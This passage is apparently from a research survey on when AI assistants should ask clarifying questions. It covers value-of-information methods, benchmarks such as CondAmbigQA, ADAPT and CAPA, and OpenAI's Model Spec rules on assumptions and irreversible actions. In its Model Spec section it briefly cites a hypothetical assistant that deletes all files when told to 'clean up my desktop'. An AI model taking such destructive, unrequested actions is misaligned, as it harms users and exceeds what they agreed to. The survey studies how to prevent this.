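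Some tasks come close to that. *Active Task Disambiguation with LLMs* (Kobalczyk, Astorga and colleagues, 2025) tests its method on the game of 20 Questions, in which one player thinks of an animal and the other has to name it. Each animal is a different final answer, so any question that narrows the field is useful. A language model lists 20 animals that fit the answers so far, proposes five yes-or-no questions, and answers each question for each animal. The method then picks the question that splits the list most evenly. A 10-to-10 split gains 1 bit of information, while "Is it a giraffe?", which splits the list 1 to 19, gains 0.29.

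Questions chosen this way led to the right animal sooner than questions GPT-3.5-turbo or GPT-4o-mini chose unaided, but the gap was much smaller for GPT-4o-mini, the stronger model. Treating the listed animals as equally likely also worked better than using the model's own probabilities, which were biased toward certain animals.

Kobalczyk and colleagues found a similar improvement in programming, where the questions were test cases and the method picked the ones that best separated the candidate programs. The measure fits less well here, because it counts a difference between programs the same whether or not it matters to the user. For example, two programs that search a list might differ only in what they return when the item is missing, which matters only if the user's lists have gaps. Kobalczyk and colleagues also say that their method leaves open how to tell that a request is ambiguous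 and when to stop asking.

Grand, Pepe and colleagues (2026), in *Shoot First, Ask Questions Later?*, use information gain to choose a question and something closer to the value of information to decide whether to ask it. They adapted the board game Battleship so that a player can either fire at a square or ask a yes-or-no question of a partner who sees the hidden ships. Their program keeps a sample of the boards that are still possible and picks the question with the highest information gain. It asks that question only if its best chance of a hit after the answer, multiplied by a factor γ between 0 and 1 that discounts for the delay, is higher than its best chance now. If the answer would raise the chance from 40% to 50%, the program asks only when γ is above 0.8.

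With this method and a calculation of the best square to fire at, Llama-4-Scout, a fairly weak model, raised its win rate from 8% to 82% against human players and from 0% to 67% against GPT-5, at about 1% of GPT-5's cost. Part of the improvement came from dropping questions that could not have told the model anything new, which made up 18.5% of those it asked on its own. But a program can check every question against Battleship's fixed set of possible boards, and nobody can list what a user might want in the same way.

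*CLAIM* (Yang, Zhao and Dou, 2026) relies on uncertainty for a broader range of requests. It has several language models answer the same request and groups the answers by meaning. If the entropy across the groups reaches a fixed threshold, that counts in favour of asking, and a second model separately checks whether the request lacks essential information. The method gives priority to the candidate question whose simulated answer reduces the entropy most. Yang and colleagues use the results as training data. The threshold is the same whether a mistake would spoil a lunch order or leak a salary review.

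### Estimating the value with a language model

In September 2026, Nguyen-Hien and colleagues published REVOIR (Rational Enquiry via Value-of-Information Reasoning), a method that estimates the value of information in ordinary conversation. It needs no training because it uses a series of prompts to an existing language model. For questions of fact, each turn goes as follows.

1. The model proposes five things the user might mean and scores each from 0 to 10 for how well it fits the conversation. The scores, scaled to add up to 1, serve as probabilities.
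2. The model writes an answer based on these guesses and scores how well that answer would serve each possible intent. The weighted average is the value of acting now.
3. The model writes five clarifying questions. For each question, it simulates the reply of a user with each intent, revises its guesses, writes the answer it would then give and scores that. The weighted average, minus the cost of the messages, is the value of asking.
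4. If the best question has a higher value than acting now, the assistant asks it. Otherwise it answers.

When the user can correct a wrong answer, the value of acting also includes the value of a second attempt after a simulated correction. REVOIR sets the probability of a correction to 1 minus the weight of its leading guess, which gives 30% in the Alex case, as in the middle row of the table.

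The method looks only one question ahead, so the assistant can stop asking too early. Suppose there are four equally likely Alexes, the assistant can ask only yes-or-no questions, and leaving the email as an unaddressed draft is worth 5. After one question that halves the list, a guess is also worth 5. After two, it is worth 10. Because the first question adds no value by itself, the assistant leaves the draft, even if answering two questions would take the user almost no effort.

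### How well it works

One of the two tests uses CondAmbigQA, a set of 2,000 ambiguous questions drawn from AmbigQA. Each question from the simulated user has one intended reading, and another language model scores the assistant's final answer from 0 to 1. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues compared REVOIR with ReAct, a common way of prompting a model to reason before choosing each step. They also built REIGN, a version of REVOIR that differs only in maximising information gain, so the two measures can be compared directly.

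REVOIR, which looks for useful answers, needed fewer questions than methods that look for certainty. With the small model Llama-3.1-8B, in tests where an answer ended the conversation, REVOIR scored 0.537 after an average of 1.9 questions under its tightest word limits and 0.553 after 5.6 questions under the loosest. REIGN never scored above 0.540, and it asked nine questions under the loosest limits. With GPT-5.4-mini, REIGN and a simpler method that asked until entropy fell below a threshold came close to REVOIR's scores, but they needed 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions.

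It did much less for the quality of the answers. With the small model, plain ReAct scored 0.541 after 3.8 questions. Answering at once scored 0.495, and a model that already had the correct answer and only had to reword it scored 0.619, so no method could score much higher than the others. Among methods that could ask, the highest score was 0.564. It came from running ReAct 20 times and taking a vote, which used more than three times as much text as any REVOIR setting.

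The other test is ADAPT, a simulated kitchen in which the assistant makes meals for users with hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk or drinks served first. The score is the share of these preferences that the assistant satisfies. All the methods below used Llama-3.1-70B. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues took every result except their own from the paper that introduced ADAPT.

| Method | Familiar users | New users | Questions per task |
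|---|---|---|---|
| Never asks | 27.5% | 28.6% | 0 |
| ReAct | 36.1% | 36.8% | 2.3–2.4 |
| Fine-tuned to ask (Reflection-DPO) | 44.1% | 42.9% | 9.5–9.8 |
| Always asks | 52.1% | 50.8% | 22 |
| REVOIR | 51.5% | 49.5% | 2.0–2.2 |
| REVOIR with examples of other users | 58.8% | 56.0% | 2.0–2.1 |
| Knows the preferences | 65.5% | 65.5% | 0 |

With examples, REVOIR satisfied 56–59% of preferences and asked roughly a fifth as many questions as the fine-tuned policy, which satisfied 43–44%. REVOIR did better even though it had to ask all its questions before starting to cook, while the other methods could also ask during cooking.

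The rule for when to ask can't explain all of REVOIR's lead. The assistant that always asked collected ten times as many answers and still did worse than REVOIR with examples, so part of the difference must come from how each used its information. The versions in the table also track each preference separately. When REVOIR kept the same rule for asking but weighed whole sets of preferences, without examples, it satisfied 35.0% of preferences for familiar users and 33.0% for new ones, slightly less than ReAct.

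Neither test penalized questions much. On ADAPT, the penalty for each question was equivalent to 0.05 percentage points of preference satisfaction. On CondAmbigQA, there was no penalty for messages within a word limit, which at its tightest was 100 words for the assistant and 50 for the user. REVOIR therefore stopped asking mostly because it estimated that another question would help little. That estimate may have been too low on ADAPT, since the model given every preference did 7 to 10 points better.

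### When the user can correct a wrong answer

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues reran CondAmbigQA with a simulated user who could reject an answer and explain what was wrong with it. The arithmetic in the Alex case implies that an assistant should ask less in this setting, because the user can correct a wrong guess. REVOIR did ask less, and at a middling word limit its questions fell from an average of 4.0 per conversation to 1.7. Including the 1.3 corrections it received, the user had to step in 3.1 times instead of 4.0. This total fell at every word limit except the tightest, where it rose from 1.9 to 2.2.

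The other methods called on the user more often than before. At the same mid-range limit, REIGN went from 5.3 questions to 6.9 questions and corrections, and the entropy threshold method went from 3.9 to 11.9. A rule that aims for certainty cannot account for the fact that a mistake now does less harm.

Ordinary reasoning agents made the opposite mistake. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues ran ReAct on GPT-5.4-mini at five levels of reasoning effort, the setting that controls how much a model writes to itself before it responds. Above the "low" level, the agent asked for very few clarifications, and its answers improved only slightly and inconsistently. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5 showed similar trends. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues conclude that these models use the extra reasoning to compose a better answer, not to consider whether they need to know more. The counts are consistent with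 that conclusion, but they can't establish on their own what the models were reasoning about. All three models are small, and larger ones may behave differently.

### Simulated users and automatic scores

No real users took part in these conversations, and REVOIR's estimates rely on a model to predict what users would reply and how good its answers would be. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues had nine people from their university check the simulated user and the automatic scores on CondAmbigQA by reading past conversations. The readers agreed with the simulated user about whether an answer was satisfactory in 72 of 89 cases, but they would have rejected only 8 of the 18 answers it rejected. Real users might therefore correct the assistant less often than the simulated one did. When readers preferred one of two answers, the automatic score favoured the same one in 41 of 57 pairs. That agreement is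 reasonable, but differences of a hundredth of a point between methods still seem unreliable.

They also tested a less cooperative simulated user, which answered a fifth of the clarifying questions with replies like "Just go with your best guess." REVOIR still had the highest scores with both Llama models when the first answer was final. Like other simulations, though, this one did not model users losing patience with the assistant.

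With Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, answering immediately scored higher than every method that could ask a clarifying question, as long as the model did more than minimal reasoning. Asked who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*, it listed the actors from the 1947 film, the 1994 remake and three television versions, while GPT-5.4-mini named only the actor from 1947. The scoring did not penalise length or answers to interpretations the user didn't intend, so a list that included the right actor scored well even though a user who wanted one name would have had to read through five.

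## Hedging, stated assumptions and the rules developers set

Listing five Santas is one way to handle an unclear question without asking the user to clarify. An assistant can also pick one reading and tell the user which, produce a draft that is easy to change, or infer the intent from what it knows about the user. Each of these has drawbacks, as asking a question does, so an assistant has to weigh them in the same way.

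### Four alternatives to a question

Answering every possible meaning of a request works well when there are few of them and each answer is short. If a user asks for the capital of Georgia, "Tbilisi if you mean the country, Atlanta if you mean the US state" takes a couple of seconds to read, which is less time than answering a clarifying question. With more meanings or longer answers, the user has more to read. Few people would want two versions of a twenty-page report when one question would have shown which they needed.

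Stating an assumption adds only a line and makes a wrong guess easier to notice. *Fewer Clarifications, Better Code* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks a coding assistant to "normalize" some data. This could mean min–max scaling, which typically rescales the values to between 0 and 1, or z-scores, which give each value's distance from the average in standard deviations. Both versions run without errors, so the user may not notice the wrong one for weeks.

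Suppose the assistant is 70% sure which method the user means, and the right code is worth 10 points. A wrong guess loses 2 points if the user notices it and all 10 if they don't. If users notice half of the wrong guesses when the assistant doesn't state its assumption, guessing is worth 8.2 points on average. If a one-line note stating the assumption raises that share to 95%, guessing is worth about 9.3. If asking a question loses 1 point, it is worth 9, so the note is slightly better, provided it isn't buried at the end of a long reply. But a note can't undo a leak, such as sending a salary review to the wrong Alex.

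A draft helps when people can't describe what they want but would recognise it. Reading a draft takes time, so for a long piece of work the assistant can show an outline first. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, GPT-5.4 Thinking gained a similar feature in March 2026. It can show its plan at the start, and the user can redirect it while it works. This takes less effort than answering a question because a satisfied user doesn't have to respond, but a user who isn't watching will miss the chance to object.

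Using what is known about the user adds no reading time. It is the best option when the user's past choices have all been the same and the new task resembles the old ones. The user may never learn that there was a choice, but a short note such as "using z-scores, as in your last project" mostly prevents this.

Developers also have a commercial reason to keep hedges short. In another update, in March 2026, OpenAI made GPT-5.3 Instant give fewer of the caveats that the company considered unnecessary and disruptive to the conversation.

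### How GPT-4 answered vague requests

*On Overcoming Miscalibrated Conversational Priors in LLM-based Chatbots* (Herlihy, Neville and colleagues, 2024) studies which of these responses a chatbot chooses by default. The paper calls a chatbot's usual mix of response types its "conversational prior". It sorts replies mainly into refusals, direct answers, hedges, clarifications (up to three questions) and interrogations (more than three). If a user asks "Is my outfit appropriate for the event?", a direct answer is yes, a hedge goes through dress codes, fabrics and colours, and a clarification asks what the user is wearing and what the dress code is.

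Herlihy and colleagues first took 600 English requests from OpenAssistant, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and had a language model label them. In more than 23%, missing information made a good answer difficult. For instance, one user wanted places to park near 72nd Street, and another asked why a friend barely talked to them anymore. The researchers tested the labelling on artificial examples but say that people still need to check it.

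They then gave GPT-4 these requests and a set of artificial ones asking for film, gift or plant recommendations. GPT-4 hedged and asked questions more often as the requests became vaguer, but direct answers remained by far the most common response even to the vaguest. The typical reply to a very vague request was a long direct answer padded with explanations or extra recommendations, unlike the long, hedged reply that Herlihy and colleagues use to introduce the problem.

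To test whether asking would have worked better, the researchers simulated users who wanted a film that met up to four requirements, such as suitability for a certain age group. The users stated only some of these at first and gave the rest if asked. When GPT-4 asked a few questions before recommending anything, its films met more of the requirements, especially when the original request was very vague. Hedged replies scored lower than direct ones.

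Two features of this test favoured asking. The conversation ended as soon as GPT-4 recommended something, so a user who got the wrong films couldn't ask for others. The score was also an average over all the recommended films, so when a list covered several tastes, each film meant for people with other tastes lowered the score. The scoring in the CondAmbigQA tests had the opposite bias, in favour of long lists. Skipping an irrelevant film takes a real user a little time, so a fair score for hedging probably lies between the two.

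Herlihy and colleagues measured the burden on the user by counting the words in GPT-4's first reply. Clarifying questions were the shortest replies at every level of vagueness. Direct answers were the longest when the request was very vague, and hedges were the longest when the request was complete. The count leaves out the user's typing and the recommendations that follow the question, so it understates the burden of a clarifying question.

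Herlihy and colleagues instructed GPT-4 to ask about important factors the user had not mentioned and otherwise to answer directly. Its recommendations for very vague requests improved, and it answered complete requests directly. With the vaguest requests, it tended to ask too many questions, often more than three. Telling it to consider whether it had enough information changed little. A method that looked up the five most similar past requests and chose the type of response that had worked best for them did slightly better than the fixed instruction.

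All the users in these conversations were simulated and answered patiently, and GPT-4 is several generations old. The study is good evidence that one widely used chatbot asked too few questions for the task it was given, but current models may behave differently.

### Why people leave things out

Park, Donahue and Raghavan (2026), in *When to Ask a Question*, argue that a vague request is often a sensible one. Someone who asks for a picture of a robot relaxing under a tree may slightly prefer an oak, but typing "oak" takes effort. A rational user states only the preferences that are worth the time to state. The result isn't quite what they wanted, but it is good enough and took them far less work. Answering a question about the tree would take the effort they had decided to save.

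On the other hand, the user doesn't know how much the assistant could infer from one more detail. Park and colleagues study this with a simple mathematical model. A task has n details, each with two options, and users fall into two groups with opposite tastes. Each user departs from their group's usual choice on any given detail with probability p. The assistant knows these tendencies but not which group the user belongs to. It asks about k details and guesses the others, and the user's score is

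U = n − k − B

where B is the number of wrong guesses. Each question therefore costs as much as one correct detail is worth.

With ten details, two groups of equal size, and p = 10%, an assistant that asks nothing gets half the details right, for a score of 5. If it asks about one detail and assumes that the user's other choices match that answer, it gets 82% of the remaining nine right, for a score of about 7.4. Asking raises the score because one answer improves nine guesses. When p is 40%, the answer is little help in guessing the rest, and asking scores only 4.7, less than not asking, so the assistant should guess.

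Suppose instead that 90% of users belong to the first group and p is again 10%. Giving everyone the majority's choices scores 8.2 on average, while asking one question scores 7.4. Asking two questions can't score more than 8, even if every guess is right. The assistant therefore gets the highest average by asking nothing, but that average combines a score of 9 for the majority with a score of 1 for everyone else. Park and colleagues point out that an assistant that maximises the average will serve users with unusual tastes poorly, even if it calculates the value of each question correctly.

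They also examine a kind of hedge in which a single output mixes the tastes of both groups, such as a holiday plan with some museums and some restaurants. Mixing never beats the best guess on average. To see when it might be preferable, they use a measure of welfare that can give more weight to people with low scores:

W = 1/(1 − γ) × E[ Σ U^(1−γ) ]

When γ is 0, this adds up the scores. When γ is 0.5, it adds up their square roots (times a constant). Suppose two equally likely users have opposite tastes on all ten details. Following one user's tastes gives scores of 10 and 0, while mixing gives 5 and 5. The average score is 5 either way, but the average square root is 1.6 for following one user and 2.2 for mixing. So the case for mixing depends on valuing fairness between users. It also assumes that each detail counts separately, which suits a holiday plan better than an email, where a formal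 opening would clash with a curt ending.

Caring more about the worst-off users can mean asking fewer questions. In the model, the best number of questions first rises with γ (when p is small) and then falls, because asking about everything would leave every user with a score of 0. The best number can keep rising if each question takes less off the score. Park and colleagues took 5,000 people's rankings of ten kinds of sushi, counted each person's top two as liked, and deducted the equivalent of 0.3 of a correct detail for each question. Four questions gave the best average score, but the best number was nine at γ = 5 and all ten at γ = 10.

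With γ at 0, asking did better than not asking only once the assistant had asked three sushi questions. An assistant that looks only one question ahead, as REVOIR does, might therefore never have asked the first. The model is also simplified in that every user finds questions equally annoying and nobody can correct the result. Park and colleagues also assume that the assistant knows how tastes are distributed, which a language model trained on an uneven sample of human writing may not.

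### Learning from earlier sessions

If a user has already explained what they mean by "normalize", an assistant shouldn't need to ask again. In July 2026, Xu and colleagues published CAPA, a benchmark that tests whether coding assistants can use past conversations in this way.

Xu and colleagues took programming tasks with clear instructions from HumanEval, a public test set, and had language models rewrite them as requests from simulated users. Each user had two fixed habits that made their requests unclear, such as leaving out context or using a technical term in their own sense. The result was 600 sessions in 60 sets of ten. The first five sessions in each set show the user's habits and how the user resolves the confusion, and the other five are for testing. In each test session, the assistant has up to eight turns to ask questions or submit code, and hidden tests are the main check on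 whether the code does what the user wanted.

Access to the user's five earlier sessions raised the share of tasks solved on the first turn by an average of 15.6 percentage points across twelve models. The share solved within eight turns rose by only 6.8 points, so the history mostly saved time on tasks the models would have solved anyway. Claude Opus 4.8 did best, rising from 24.3% to 60.3% on the first turn. The models still had plenty of room to improve, since GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro solved about 90% of the original, clearly worded tasks on the first turn.

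A control experiment suggests that the gains depend less on information about the individual user than they seemed to. Xu and colleagues gave three of the models five sessions from other users, from which the models could learn how such conversations usually go but not what the current user meant.

| Model | Solved on first turn, no history | With other users' sessions | With the same user's sessions |
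|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2.3% | 29.0% | 31.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 15.3% | 15.7% | 17.7% |
| GLM-5.2 | 18.7% | 34.7% | 46.7% |

Nearly all of GPT-5.5's improvement came from being given any past sessions. Information about the particular user added 2 points each for GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro and 12 for GLM-5.2. One possible explanation is that the examples led GPT-5.5 to submit code straight away when it would otherwise have asked a question first, but the published figures don't separate opening questions from failed attempts.

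Giving the models more organised memories didn't reliably help. With mem0, a general memory system that extracts facts from past conversations, GPT-5.5 solved only 11.7% of tasks on the first turn. Xu and colleagues had more success when a separate language model first checked whether the history contained consistent evidence about how to read the new request. The assistant then received a pointer to the most informative session or, if there was no such evidence, a description of what remained unclear. With this check, GPT-5.5 solved 44.3% on the first turn and GLM-5.2 solved 51.3%, though DeepSeek V4 Pro hardly improved.

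CAPA's users never change their habits. A real programmer might want z-scores in one project and min–max scaling in the next, and an assistant that had learned the first preference too well would apply it to the second project without asking. *Pinning Decisions Before Failure* (2026) proposes that the assistant store the user's decision as something a computer can run. For "normalize", this might be a test that fails if the code uses the wrong method. The assistant then doesn't have to ask again or guess from old conversations, because the project contains the answer. A written reminder would be less dependable. In CIFE, a benchmark that *Pinning Decisions Before Failure* cites, fourteen models strictly followed the constraints on their code only 39% to 66% of the time.

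### What OpenAI tells its models to do

OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave, the Model Spec, have included one about clarifying questions from the start. In the first edition, from 2024, its heading was "Ask clarifying questions when necessary," which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces in *On OpenAI's Model Spec*. By February 2025, as he records in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, it had become "State assumptions, and ask clarifying questions when appropriate." The new wording includes a way to deal with an unclear request other than asking a question. When OpenAI announced that edition, it described clarifying assumptions and uncertain details as part of understanding what the user is trying to achieve.

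The words "when appropriate" leave the model to make the hard judgment of when to ask. OpenAI (2025) is more specific in the introduction to the October 2025 edition, which gives the example of an assistant that deletes all the files when a user says "clean up my desktop". To avoid such mistakes, the assistant should work out which actions are sensitive to assumptions about what the user wants, and ask questions as appropriate. This is close to the value-of-information rule, but the introduction doesn't explain how to weigh the value of an answer against the user's time.

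In the February 2025 edition, the rule about assumptions and questions was a "guideline", the Spec's lowest level of authority. In the October edition, OpenAI says that context can implicitly override a guideline, and gives the user's history as one example. A model can therefore skip the question if past sessions have already answered it, or if the user is plainly in a hurry. Both exceptions fit the theory, since asking is less useful in the first case and more burdensome in the second.

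OpenAI is more cautious about actions than about answers. In the October edition, it tells assistants to take extra care with actions that are hard to reverse, such as deleting a file or sending an email. Under principles it added in September 2025, agents should also prefer reversible approaches, and minimise and disclose irreversible actions. This matches the arithmetic in the Alex case, where asking a question was worth most when nobody could unsend the message.

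Another of the September principles says that an agent may act only within a scope it has agreed with the user, explicitly or implicitly, including which actions it may take and what they may cost. OpenAI compares this to a consultant's contract. The agent needs the user's agreement before going outside the scope, however sure it is of what the user wants, so the requirement doesn't depend on the value of information. This gives some protection against an assistant that is confident and wrong, but less when the agreement is implicit, because the assistant has to infer what the user has agreed to.

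An agreed scope also helps when the user won't be available later, because it settles some questions before the work starts. In other cases there may be no user at all. Many companies connect OpenAI's models to their own software, which often requires replies in a precise format, and OpenAI notes that the model can't detect whether an end user is involved. If a program needs a list of prices, "Which currency do you mean?" may simply cause an error. The 2024 edition had a separate default for this, "Support the different needs of interactive chat and programmatic use." Under the theory, a question that nobody will answer has no value, so the assistant should make its best guess and state the assumption where the format allows it, or not act if a mistake would be serious.

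In its Model Spec, OpenAI sets defaults for many smaller choices, such as whether a request for code calls for a detailed explanation or just code that runs. OpenAI argues that working out these answers from general principles in every conversation would be impractical and would make its models less predictable. A published default works somewhat like an assumption stated in advance, except that most users have probably never read the Model Spec.

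None of this shows what the models do. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI calls the Spec partly a description and partly a target. Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, tested OpenAI's models on 596 short prompts covering the Spec's rules for text conversations, with GPT-5 Thinking as the judge. GPT-4o complied in 72% of cases, GPT-5 Thinking in 89% and GPT-5.4 Thinking in 87%. These figures cover rules on subjects ranging from tone to dangerous requests, and Guo and Wolfe give no separate result for clarifying questions. They also left out agentic settings, where a model that guesses wrong can delete somebody's files.

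## Whether chat models notice ambiguity and whether they then ask

Researchers have directly tested what chat models do with unclear requests, which compliance scores for a whole rulebook don't show. These tests have measured three different abilities. In the earlier example, a user with two contacts named Alex says "send the report to Alex". When told to judge the wording, a model may label the request ambiguous. When it has to pick a recipient, it may give 70% of its probability to one Alex and 30% to the other. When it simply receives the request, it may ask which Alex the user means.

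A model can have any of these abilities without the others. It might label nearly every request ambiguous and still assign a 99% probability to the first Alex. It might assign 70% to one Alex and 30% to the other, then send the email without asking. Or it might ask before every email, including those with only one possible recipient.

### Judging a question and answering it

In May 2026, Su and Cardie tested whether ten models could recognize ambiguous questions and whether they asked for clarification when answering them. They drew 1,000 questions at random from AmbigQA, which labels 575 of them ambiguous and 425 clear. In one test, the models had to answer each question, and GPT-5-nano then recorded whether each answer contained a clarifying question. In another, the models had to label each question ambiguous or unambiguous, explain the label and list any different interpretations.

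| Model | Ambiguous questions it labelled ambiguous | Clear questions it labelled ambiguous | Asked about ambiguous questions | Asked about clear questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 80.3% | 61.9% | 0.5% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 75.5% | 51.8% | 0.3% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 69.7% | 68.2% | 1.9% | 2.8% |
| Claude Haiku | 68.7% | 61.6% | 4.9% | 5.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 68.0% | 63.3% | 0.3% | 0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 65.2% | 60.5% | 0.2% | 0% |
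| GPT-4.1 mini | 61.2% | 41.4% | 0.7% | 0.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 60.3% | 49.2% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet | 54.8% | 30.4% | 2.3% | 0.2% |
| GPT-4 | 15.0% | 5.9% | 0.5% | 0% |

Nine of the ten models labelled more than half of the ambiguous questions correctly, but none asked for clarification in more than 4.9% of its answers to them. Su and Cardie call this pattern "knowing but not showing".

This overstates how well the models recognized ambiguity, because most of them also labelled many clear questions ambiguous. GPT-4o caught the most ambiguous questions but also labelled 62% of the clear ones ambiguous. It did the same for about 65% of the rewritten questions, which people had reworded to have only one answer. Qwen2.5-14B did about as well as labelling 70% of questions ambiguous at random. Claude Sonnet was best at telling the two kinds apart, labelling ambiguous questions ambiguous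 24 percentage points more often than clear ones.

The instructions probably encouraged false alarms, because they told the models to count a question as ambiguous if it could refer to different time periods or contexts, which is true of many questions. Some of the apparent false alarms may also have been justified, since the people who labelled AmbigQA sometimes missed valid answers.

Only Claude Sonnet asked for clarification noticeably more often when a question was ambiguous than when it was clear, and its rate of 2.3% amounts to about 13 questions. Claude Haiku asked slightly more often when the question was clear.

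Su and Cardie repeated the tests with Wikipedia passages added, as if the assistant had a search tool. Average accuracy rose from 54% to 67% on clear questions and from 46% to 55% on ambiguous ones. No model asked more often, and Claude Haiku's rate of asking about ambiguous questions fell from 4.9% to 2.4%. Su and Cardie suggest that models take the passages as a sign that the question is answerable, and they see little improvement in recognising ambiguity. Their figures suggest slightly more benefit, since for nine of the ten models the passages widened the gap between the share of ambiguous questions and the share of clear questions that the model called ambiguous. Claude Sonnet's gap grew from 24 points to 34, while its rate of asking about ambiguous questions fell from 2.3% to 0.3%.

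The models also explained ambiguity differently from human annotators. They more often pointed to people or things that share a name, and less often to an unclear level of detail. For example, "Where did fighting happen in WWI?" could be answered with Europe, the Western Front or a single battle. Such a question would not count as ambiguous on the stricter test that Lee and colleagues applied to AmbigQA, because all three answers are true. The models' explanations may therefore be closer to that standard than to the annotators'.

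Three features of the study limit what it shows about asking. Su and Cardie told the models to answer directly, which discourages questions. They also counted hedges as answers, so a reply that gave both the capital of the country Georgia and the capital of the US state would be counted the same way as a guess. Finally, none of the ten models dates from 2026. The text describes the two Claude models as version 3.5, though one table lists version 4.5, and the other eight are older than GPT-5.

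### Asking without an instruction

HumanAgencyBench comes closer to testing what a model does by default. Sturgeon and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write 500 open-ended requests that each lacked crucial information, and sent them to 25 models without telling them whether to ask or answer. OpenAI's o3 scored each reply by deducting points from ten. For example, a reply lost four points if its questions missed the most important gap.

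The average score was 24.2%, and 12 of the older models scored below 10%, so they almost never asked. But GPT-5 (with and without extended thinking), Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.1, all released in 2025, scored between 62% and 81%, so the asking rates in the table above are a poor guide to newer models.

It is less clear that the newer models know when to ask. Every request in this test lacked something crucial, so a model that asked about every request would have scored well too. The scores also combine how often a model asks with how good its questions are, so a score of 81% doesn't mean the model asked 81% of the time.

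The behaviour can also be fragile. The October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 67%, far above other models of its generation, but almost any addition to the request, such as a word limit or an instruction to act as a helpful assistant, lowered its score. Sturgeon and colleagues couldn't explain why, and they did not see such sensitivity in other models on the benchmark's other measures. Companies that build products on a model nearly always add their own instructions, so a score from bare requests may not reflect what users see.

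### Ambiguous to one model but not to another

A model may also fail to ask because it doesn't know that a question is ambiguous. "Who voiced the snake in the Jungle Book?" has two answers, Sterling Holloway for the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson for the 2016 film. As Tang, Tomov and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Is a Clarification?*, one model may know both films while another knows only the later one.

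Tang and colleagues therefore define two sets of answers to a question x:

- W(x) contains every answer that is correct under some reading of the question.
- M(x) contains the answers in W(x) to which a given model assigns more than a negligible probability.

The size of W(x) measures how ambiguous the question is in the world, and the size of M(x) measures how ambiguous it is to the model. In this example, W(x) has two members. M(x) has two for a model that knows both films and one for a model that knows only the 2016 version. On AmbigQA, larger models tended to have larger sets M(x), but even the strongest model's sets were much smaller on average than W(x).

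To estimate M(x), their method, CircleClar, checks whether the model can go from an answer to a question and back again.

1. The model lists all the plausible answers it can think of, several times over.
2. For each answer, it rewrites the question so that this answer should be the only correct one. For Johansson, it might ask who voiced the snake in the 2016 film.
3. It answers the rewritten question several times. CircleClar keeps the original answer only if it is the most common reply and comes up often enough.

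This method recovered the sets of answers more accurately than any competing method in seven of twelve combinations of model and dataset. Its check would not catch a false answer that the model gives every time. For factual questions, Tang and colleagues found that the number of answers that passed the check was a useful basis for deciding whether to answer, ask or abstain.

Some of the answers that Su and Cardie counted as failures to ask may therefore have come from models that had learned only one answer. But that is probably not the whole explanation, because the models asked even less when they had Wikipedia passages that could have shown them other readings.

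The distinction also doesn't help a user who meant the 1967 film and gets the answer "Scarlett Johansson". An assistant with web search could find the other film, or ask which film the user means before it knows the cast. The ambiguity between the two Alexes comes from the address book, so any model that can read the list has the information it needs.

### Do questions follow the model's own uncertainty?

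*Reference Games as a Testbed for the Alignment of Model Uncertainty* (Ali, Sieker and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models ask more when their probabilities are split. It uses a game in which the possible meanings of a description are easy to list. The players see three grids of nine coloured squares. A speaker describes one grid, for example by saying that the middle square is dark purple, and a listener has to pick it out. The descriptions came from recorded games between people.

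Ali and colleagues first had three models pick a grid from the speaker's opening description. They ran each model five times on each item and treated the share of matching picks as the model's confidence. Then they reran the game and told the models to ask a clarifying question when uncertain. The table gives results for about 480 items.

| | GPT-5-mini | Qwen2.5-VL-72B |
|---|---|---|
| Picked the right grid when it had to answer | 91% | 77% |
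| Average confidence | 99% | 91% |
| Asked when told to ask if uncertain | 13% | 24% |
| Asked on the easiest grids | 6% | 26% |
| Asked on the hardest grids | 17% | 24% |
| Accuracy in the first run on items it later asked about | 71% | 78% |

GPT-5-mini mostly asked when it made sense to. It asked more often when the grids were hard to tell apart, and it had been right only 71% of the time on the items it asked about, which is close to the odds in the Alex case.

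Qwen2.5-VL-72B asked nearly twice as often, but whether it asked hardly depended on how uncertain it was. It asked about a quarter of the time regardless of difficulty. The full set of nearly 12,000 items showed a weak link between uncertainty and asking, since the model's accuracy had been 63% on the items it asked about and 71% overall. A smaller version, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, almost never asked, although it picked the right grid only 53% of the time.

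One of the researchers then answered all 116 questions that Qwen2.5-VL-72B had asked in the smaller set. Only 42% addressed the actual difficulty. Many of the others were like "Could you please clarify which grid you are referring to?", and the researcher answered those with a clearer description of the grid. The model was right on 90 of the 116 items before it received the answers and on 86 afterwards, so the questions had no value by the value-of-information measure. Its confidence rose slightly. Ali and colleagues didn't run this part with GPT-5-mini, which might have made better use of the replies.

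### Vague instructions and similar objects

*Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, September 2026) includes GPT-5.5, a model released in 2026. In its puzzle task, a person sees a target pattern of four pieces and tells the AI which piece to place where. The AI sees 24 similar pieces but not the pattern. If the person says "the pink spiral piece" and two pieces match, the AI has much the same problem as an assistant with two contacts called Alex.

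Poelitz and colleagues measured GPT-4.1's uncertainty in more than one way. The model assigned an average probability of 97% to the number of the piece it placed, but only 53% of its placements were right. When they separately asked it to state a probability for every available piece, it gave the one it had placed an average of 55%. That average was close to its actual accuracy, but the stated probabilities were not much help in spotting individual mistakes. A randomly chosen correct placement had a higher stated probability than a randomly chosen wrong one about 65% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

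They then varied the task in two ways. When they made the instructions vaguer, errors rose from 0% to 77%, and the entropy of the stated probabilities rose from 1.9 to 4.0 bits. An entropy of 4.6 bits would mean that the model gave all 24 pieces the same probability. GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 all became less certain and placed fewer pieces.

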